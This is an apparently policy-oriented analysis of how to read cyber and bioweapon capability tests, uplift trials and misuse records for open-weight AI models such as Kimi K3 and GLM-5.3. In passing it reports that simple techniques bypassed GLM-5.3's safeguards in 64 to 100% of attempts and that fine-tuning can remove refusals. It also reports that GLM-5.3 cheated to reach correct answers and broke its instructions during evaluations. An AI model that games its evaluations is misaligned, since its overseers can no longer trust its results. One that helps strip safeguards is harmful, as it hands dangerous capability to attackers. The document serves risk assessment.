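UK AISI and CAISI released a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. The table's average ExploitBench score for closed models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

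| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws for which the model achieved code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full completions of the network attack in ten runs | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

ExploitBench, the test on which K3 scored 32%, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, a model earns partial credit for up to 16 achievements, which range from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. K3 earned all its credit for partial progress and never reached the most serious outcome, so its score does not mean that a third of its attacks worked.

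On these figures, K3 is "far behind" its rivals, as the headline on Shen's article put it. Yet in one run out of ten, it completed all 32 steps without human help. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Both claims are accurate, because a model can trail its rivals and still be able to attack a small firm with poor security, and the existence of a stronger closed model doesn't make that firm any safer.

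To judge what blocking K3 would achieve, a government needs to compare it with GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. K3 scored eight percentage points higher and got six steps further. These improvements are real but much smaller than the gap between K3 and the closed models.

Attackers can try more than once, so if each run has a 10% chance of succeeding, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. In a real company, a failed attempt may set off an alarm and end the attack, but the simulated network has no such penalty. Its builders also deliberately included a route through it, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. In the earlier ransomware example, the biggest obstacle was getting a malicious program past the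 company's defences, and the simulation leaves most of those defences out.

### What to ask about a test

A fair comparison of hacking ability needs the safeguards off on both sides. AISI and CAISI switched off the filters around the closed American models, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the closed models' scores overstate what an ordinary criminal could get from the public versions, which have their filters on. A criminal who cannot get past those filters might do better with K3 than with a closed model that scores higher in every row of the table.

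Testers have to leave a model's safeguards on to find out what criminals can get from it. When CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose. Such results show whether a model will attempt a task, which is easy to confuse with whether it can complete it. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but in that test CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

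Scores also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full ability. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.AI had supplied. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI left the trained refusals in place on every model, but an attacker with the weights could remove them.

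The Last Ones has nobody watching for intruders and no security software to stop them, so a model will probably do better there than in a well-run company. The missing defenders make a model look more dangerous than it is. Weak effort by testers has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A policymaker should also check how uncertain the results are. K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is also less certain than its estimates for other models, because it is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all in one piece of software.

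Error bars on a test score cover only random variation. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave its ExploitBench score as 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9. The 0.9 is a standard error, so the usual 95% range is about twice as wide, from 19.6% to 23.2%. Two weeks later, the joint assessment put the same model at 24% on the same test, outside that range, and did not explain the difference. A change in the set-up can move a score by more than the error bars suggest, so a gap of two or three points between models means little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

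Who ran the test also matters. Z.AI said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, even by accident, which may inflate their models' scores. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview scored 89.6%. On CAISI's private test, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because that test is harder.

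### Tests after July 2026

Irregular, an AI security research company, tested a copy of K3 that it hosted itself. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model in its tests to complete a multi-stage attack scenario from the CyScenarioBench set. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed one, and closed models began to do so only in early 2026. K3 completed none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

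In August, Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3, delaying the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In October, Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) described this as Irregular's best result for an openly available model. "At least once" is a generous standard because it counts a scenario even if the model failed every other attempt. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached an answer before they give it credit.

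In its own evaluation, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This suggests that GLM-5.3 gave attackers a good deal more capability than the models they could already download.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models vary. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those were the models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues presented GLM-5.3 as proof that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" among attackers, because both models can build complete attacks unaided. The two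 accounts are compatible, since two models can share an ability and differ greatly in how often they succeed.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques failed against Anthropic's guarded models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, since strong safeguards are one of its models' main selling points. The result is still plausible, because GLM-5.2 had readily helped CAISI with building exploits. But it adds less than it seems to, since fine-tuning could remove GLM-5.3's refusals anyway.

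An experiment at Epoch AI came closer to real conditions by testing a model on real software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes fixes for security flaws before the updates reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes and had it work out the flaws behind them. For about $1,000 of computing, it built attacks that could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the victim opened a web page. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox.

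This result is stronger evidence of danger than a score on a simulated network, because about 200 million people use Firefox. It also suggests that shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it would help. To judge marginal risk from this result, a policymaker would need to know how earlier open models perform against the same versions of Firefox.

In November, the testing company Vals reported the narrowest gap so far. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) gives the results of two simulated attacks on company networks. Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81% of the tasks on average, and a DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73%. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 63.2%, the original Kimi K3 37.6%, and GLM-5.3 Flash 20%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's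 GPT-6 Sol.

Vals concluded that open models eliminate the head start that companies try to give defenders by restricting their strongest systems. Two scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and K-News adds that closed developers may have stronger models they have not disclosed. The spread among the open models, from 20% to 73%, is better supported, and it makes a claim about "Chinese open models" as a group too vague to test.

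### OpenAI's worst-case study

Most of these testers tested the open models without modifying them. In August 2025, OpenAI published a study of how dangerous its open-weight model, gpt-oss, could become if someone fine-tuned it to do harm. The study compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting needed for dangerous work in biology. The best open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the top open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

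Zhang says the study concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Other open models scored about the same, so the addition was probably small by that measure. But the scores also mean that, by mid-2025, anyone could download several models that answered such questions almost as well as an expert. OpenAI, which released gpt-oss, was judging a product it wanted to publish, but it tested the version that an attacker would use.

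### When nobody has tested a model

In the RAND study *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that existing evaluation practice, largely designed for closed models, misses risks particular to open ones. They proposed four criteria for evaluations suited to open release and checked 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

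A missing evaluation is not evidence that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. A policymaker cannot tell from the figure of one in 37 how capable the other 36 families are, because it describes only what developers did. Some may be weaker than open models that others have already tested, in which case they probably add little risk. But a developer that has not looked for a dangerous ability cannot support a claim that its model lacks one.

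The reason for the gap also matters. A developer may have skipped a test it could easily have run, or had nobody to run it. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If so, the lack of an official review before an open model's release is the government's choice, not the developer's.

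In the debate over banning Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that these models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. That is possible, but the same could be true of any model, so someone who makes this argument about a particular model should say what the hidden difference is and how a better test would find it.

If a model's weights are open, outsiders can run tests whose results the developer hasn't published. Z.AI published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to take control of a model while it works for someone else. CAISI downloaded the weights and tested all three. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, and that it probably resisted takeover better than other open-weight models.

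CAISI finished assessing Z.AI's model on 8 July, three weeks after the company had released the weights. By then, nobody could recall them. The joint results for Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot released the weights, when the company could still have withheld them.

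## Reading experiments on whether models help people do harm

A capability test doesn't measure what a person can do with the model. Someone who wants to make a weapon has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the instructions, and can fail at any of these even with a model that scores well. Researchers run uplift studies to find out how much difference the model makes to such a person.

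### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as beginners in biology, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can only search the internet, while the other group can also use one or more AI models. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had a model. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, access to the model is probably the reason.

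Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking competition with 958 teams that did not. It found large productivity gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less skilled ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). But Hack The Box did not assign the agents at random, so the best-organised experienced teams may have been the ones that adopted AI, and they might have done well without it.

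Researchers use the term "uplift study" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term because it does not specify how researchers made the comparison or what they measured. Some well-known exercises had no control group. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots suggested possible pandemic viruses to students within an hour, but without a control group, nobody can tell what the students would have found with a search engine.

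Two studies from 2024 had control groups. RAND, an American research institute, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a model. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 made answers at most slightly more accurate, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises both as limited evidence of uplift. The studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's and participants only wrote plans.

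### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

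The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the random assignment. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, but four of its members admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

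| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three tasks as their main measure, and the models gave no advantage on it. The models look more helpful on the cell-growing task. If they made no difference, a gap that large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figure was 2.5%. But participants decided for themselves whether to keep coming, so this comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks, which makes one low figure less surprising.

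People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who fails at an early step drops out of the later ones too. The model group succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial (the three main ones plus a preparatory and a measuring task) in a single statistical analysis. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is an 85.5% chance that models help at all. They had not planned the analysis in advance, which left them more freedom to choose a method, but the alternatives they tried gave broadly similar answers.

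Most experts had expected the models to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual results, at 30% and 40%.

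The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The Forum's members have an interest in reassuring results. But Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from, so a funder would have had little opportunity to influence the result.

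### How much the laboratory result rules out

People who oppose restrictions are right that the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect. How much this proves depends on which effects the trial could have missed.

The difference in completion is 5.2% minus 6.6%, or −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, one or two people having a good week could change it noticeably. Statisticians measure this kind of chance variation with the standard error, which for two groups is

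√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

In each fraction, the numerator is the share who succeeded times the share who failed, and the denominator is the number of people in the group. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 7.5 points here, so it runs from roughly −9 to +6 points.

At the top of that range, models would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%, and at the bottom they would cut it to almost zero. This simple formula is rough when successes are so rare, but the more careful method that Hong and colleagues used also gives a wide range, with the model group's success rate between 0.24 and 2.62 times the internet group's.

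The trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% cut-off, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 320.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% cut-off and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Active Site had about 76 people in each group, less than a quarter of the number needed. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had raised completion to about 12%, their trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

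The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. But the tasks proved much harder than they had expected from the pilot tests.

A jump of 20 points, like the one Hong and colleagues had planned for, is well outside the interval, so mid-2025 models almost certainly did not turn large numbers of beginners into competent virus-builders in eight weeks. But "no significant effect" is weak evidence of no effect, because a doubling from a low starting rate remains plausible. The counts that Active Site observed are about 2.6 times as likely if models make no difference as if they double the completion rate, when each hypothesis is given the starting rate that best fits the counts. A policymaker who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about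 28%. The model group's progress through the intermediate steps also suggests that models helped somewhat.

The forecasters changed their estimates only slightly, about as much as this arithmetic suggests they should. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, nine raised it, and 30 left it unchanged. Parry and colleagues report that the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which models made success five times as likely, the median rose only to 0.7%, because an attacker has to do much more than finish these laboratory tasks.

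### Larger effects on written and computer-based tasks

Novices gained far more from models when they could do all the work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 people with little biology experience answer difficult questions and solve programming problems relevant to biosecurity. Some of these tasks took up to 13 hours. People with models did better than people with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

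The study's best-known figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, but Chan and colleagues repeat the claim that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. Odds are successes divided by failures, so someone who gets 5% of questions right has odds of 1 to 19. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. That is still a large gain, although novices with models got most of the questions wrong. The odds ratio's 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

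On one test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts without them 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the lead that novices with models had over them is less impressive than it appears.

The written questions also relied on a small sample of novices. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered them over two months, alternating between working with and without models, so researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks.

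Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for one long virology task, and models gave no advantage on it. People with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where models would have helped most. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because they also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

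Anthropic tested more skilled people with a newer model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence wrote a full procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The twelve who used a version of the model with its safeguards removed scored 0.64 on average, where 1 is a perfect score, and the six with only the internet scored 0.37. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the lowest control score as 0.27, perhaps because the card also includes a control group from an earlier trial.

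The average score is weak evidence of whether a procedure would work. Graders also checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the attempt. Procedures written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 on average, and the best had two. Even the best would therefore fail, although its author would have fewer mistakes left to find. Nobody carried out any of the procedures, and Anthropic noted that even a perfect one would be hard for an expert to execute.

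### Why the results differ

The laboratory trial and the computer-based study both used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4, so the quality of the models does not explain the gap between the two studies' results. By then, o3 could beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But the same generation of models gave novices no detectable help in completing the laboratory work.

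One reason is that a model can answer a written question but cannot do physical lab work. That work relies on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up through practice, such as how healthy cells look under a microscope. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single model, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps.

Physical skill is only part of the explanation. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which depends heavily on physical skill, and this was far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right sequences and chemicals. Those with access to models ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the correct ones, because the models' suggestions were often wrong. Better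 models could fix such errors even if users' physical skill stayed the same.

Novices may also be poor at getting help from a model. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while assisted novices scored 25.3%. In Active Site's laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

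How researchers score a task also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, while Active Site's main measure required success at three difficult tasks. Someone who completes the first two with a model's help but fails the third counts as a failure, just like someone who never started. This strict measure is closer to the real danger, because an attacker also needs every essential step to work. But so few people succeed on it that a small trial can easily miss a real improvement.

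Chan and colleagues therefore warn against comparing effect sizes between written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work. A fourfold effect on questions and a 1.4-fold effect in the laboratory are estimates of different quantities, so averaging them would be meaningless. For a claim about novices making a biological weapon, the laboratory trial is more relevant because the attacker would have to do laboratory work.

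Laboratory work may not remain a barrier. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that researchers overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, and that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus. They also describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly. A novice with such a robot would need less skill, but would first have to get access to one.

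### Later trials on weapon plans and hacking

In the largest recent trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Amazon was testing one of its own models before release, and Gupta and many of the co-authors work or worked there. Most participants had taken a relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

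The study found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons. It found none in biology or nuclear smuggling, and in chemistry the model improved some practical aspects of existing plans but not their science. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise a plan they had written without it. This strict standard guards against false alarms but can miss smaller improvements, so the model may still have helped in biology by less than the standard required.

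Specialists judged that 69% of the chemical plans written with the model contained expert-level instruction, but the model did not materially improve chemical plans overall. Expert-sounding output is evidence of uplift only when compared with what people produce without the model.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial with 157 people, which AISI commissioned RAND to run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants had leading closed models and half had no AI. They attempted three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Almost nobody completed the harder two, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical experience. These differences were generally not statistically significant,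 so the trial gives at most a hint that novices gain more from AI.

Less than a month after that report, RAND published a follow-up that made the trial look dated, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

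This second study had no control group, but the earlier trial is a reasonable substitute. People in that trial spent up to eight hours on the same challenges, and almost none completed the harder ones, even with 2025 chatbots. An agent that finishes them in an hour gives a beginner far more help than internet search does. But no defenders were watching for intruders, so the study shows only what an unskilled person can do to a vulnerable, unguarded system.

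The result also narrows the difference between capability tests and uplift studies for hacking. If an agent can carry out an attack from start to finish, the skill of the person who launched it hardly matters, and a test of the agent alone is a fair guide to what that person could do. In biology, the person's skill matters as long as someone has to do the laboratory work. Test scores therefore deserve more weight in claims about cyberattacks than in claims about biological weapons.

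### Whether to study novices or experts

Most of these trials recruited beginners, because people worry that AI will let amateurs do what once took years of training. Critics reply that beginners are the wrong group to study, because even a large improvement may leave them short of success, while a trained biologist may need help with only one or two steps.

Relative improvements can be misleading. Suppose 10,000 novices attempt an attack and a model doubles each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.1. Suppose also that 50 experts attempt it and the model raises each one's chance from 2% to 3%. This adds 0.5 expected successes, five times as many, although each expert's chance rose by only half. These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse with far more novices or far fewer experts. A claim about uplift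 should therefore include the starting chance of success and the number of likely attackers.

The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In RAND's hacking trial, novices seemed to gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped them most in the areas they knew least about. One warned Anthropic that this might be an illusion, because people find it harder to notice a model's mistakes outside their own field.

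Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts would mainly gain speed and breadth. A state programme might gain little in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter a great deal because it already has specialists and equipment. This account is reasonable, but none of the trials described here had trained biologists use a model for physical laboratory work. Anthropic's trial with biologists covered only written procedures.

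Such a trial would be difficult to run. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory study, explains in his post for METR that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the work is new research. Studying dangerous research with skilled people also requires stricter oversight. Until someone runs a trial with experts, a finding that beginners benefit little should not reassure policymakers about trained attackers.

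### Applying the results to open release

None of these trials was designed to measure how much publishing a model's weights adds to the risk. They also differ in ways that affect how well their results apply to open-weight models.

| Trial | Main models tested | Safeguards | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Closed models from mid-2025 | Safety filters off | Novices in a laboratory |
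| Zhang and colleagues | Closed models from mid-2025 | On, but few people reported trouble | Novices at a computer |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, a closed model | Removed | Biologists with doctorates |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Closed models from 2025 | On, and half of users met refusals | Novices and technical users |
| Gupta and colleagues | An Amazon model before release | Before Amazon added protections prompted by the trial | People with a little relevant education |

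A closed model with its safeguards removed is a fair stand-in for an equally capable open-weight model that someone has fine-tuned to stop refusing. The trials by Active Site and Anthropic come close to this condition, so it matters less that their models were closed. On one test of practical biology, the best open-weight models of mid-2025 did about as well as o3, so Active Site's results are probably a reasonable guide to what novices could have done with open-weight models at the time.

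Refusals can make a trial understate the danger of open weights. In RAND's hacking trial, the model refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. Someone with a modified open-weight model would not face these delays. But in the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. If closed models help beginners that readily, publishing an equally capable model adds less, because people can already get the same help through a website. This applies only to ordinary biology questions put to models from mid-2025. Companies have since strengthened their filters, and openly malicious requests are easier to block.

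Amazon's response to its own results would also work poorly for open weights. According to Gupta and colleagues, Amazon trained the model further to resist giving the kinds of radiological help the trial had uncovered, and updated its filters. In a repeat of the trial, the model no longer crossed the limits. With open weights, users could undo the extra training and would run the model without the filters.

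The control groups are a more serious problem. Most had the internet and no AI, which is the web-search baseline. Deciding whether to block one release requires comparing the new model with earlier open-weight models. A trial for that decision would give one group the best earlier open-weight model and another the new one, with refusals removed from both models.

Such a trial could easily become too large to run. In the invented ransomware example, a new open-weight model raised attackers' success rate from 3% to 3.5%. Detecting that half-point rise with 80% probability would take about 20,000 people in each group, by the same formula as before. Uplift studies can therefore detect large jumps in what people can do, but not the small improvement that one release may add over the last. To judge small improvements, a policymaker has to rely mainly on capability tests of the two models, with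 an occasional trial to check how far higher scores translate into better human performance.

Trials also go out of date quickly. METR notes that AI companies launched four new frontier models during Active Site's trial. Its results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and RAND's hacking agents show how much can change in that time. A trial of old models is still useful as a baseline. If Active Site repeated its trial with current models and 20% of the model group finished, the 2025 result would help show how much of the change came from better models.

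Righetti suggests running large trials about every six months, with quicker tests in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers affordable for the industry, and he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is the greater obstacle. But he limits his proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. A developer of open weights would need the result before publishing them. Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, whereas the laboratory work in Active Site's trial took eight weeks and the whole project took four people more than a year.

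## Reading records of actual misuse

Records of misuse, such as police cases, victims' reports and companies' accounts of attacks, describe what people have done with models, while tests and trials estimate what they could do. These records are the closest thing to the "demonstrated harms" in the letter of July 2026. But a crime involving AI is evidence about open release only if the offender used an open-weight model and could not easily have committed the crime without it.

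### What to ask about an incident

A policymaker can ask four questions about a reported incident. Did it happen as described? Did the offender use an open-weight model? Did the model affect the outcome? Would a closed model or an older tool have worked just as well for the offender?

Suppose police arrest a man who sent fake invoices to 200 companies, and find an open-weight model on his laptop with a log of the invoices it wrote. The case would appear in a list of crimes committed with open models. But the model made little difference if just as many companies paid when he wrote the invoices himself. And if any closed chatbot would write a polite invoice on request, publishing the weights gave him nothing he could not already get.

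Each answer requires different evidence. The laptop shows which model the man used, his earlier results show whether it helped, and someone has to try the same request on a closed model to find out whether it would have worked there. Published accounts of real incidents seldom include all three.

### How many abuse images people have found

The best-documented harm is the making of sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such images online and works to remove them, has legal permission to view and assess them. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

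The growth rate depends heavily on what one counts. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, reports containing realistic AI material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491. But its two-year total of 15,036 images and videos implies about 7,000 in 2024, so their number rose by only about 15%. Still images fell by about a third, to 4,586, while videos multiplied.

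In the first half of 2026, the foundation assessed 6,310 AI images, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). However, 2025 was a low year for still images, and the comparison leaves out that year's videos. The increase is still steep, because analysts found almost as many images in six months as in all of 2024.

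Counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse images are probably too low. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata shows that it is, so they may record a convincing fake as a photograph. They also see little of what people keep on private devices or share through encrypted services. Even so, the Internet Watch Foundation says AI-generated material is still a relatively small proportion of the reports it handles.

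Asking children directly produces much larger numbers. A study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

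Police records confirm that people make and trade this material. In February 2025, a Europol-supported operation in 19 countries identified 273 suspects in a group that distributed abuse images generated entirely by AI, and led to 25 arrests.

Nobody counts sexual images of adults as carefully. Bengio and colleagues describe the harm as well documented but say that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a large case in South Korea in 2024, in which Telegram networks spread thousands of sexual deepfakes from more than 200 schools and universities. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

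### Which models made the images

None of these totals separates open-weight models from closed ones. The claim that offenders prefer open models comes instead from analysts' observations of offenders' forums. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice", because they run offline and nobody screens the requests. Forum members warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, because the company might trace them. Some forums ban people who try Grok Imagine.

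The files that offenders exchange support this. In December 2025, analysts found 202 small add-ons for image generators on one dark web forum, many of them made to depict a particular child. An offender can make one on an ordinary computer in as little as 15 minutes, from 20 to 30 pictures. To use it offline, he also needs a copy of the image generator's weights.

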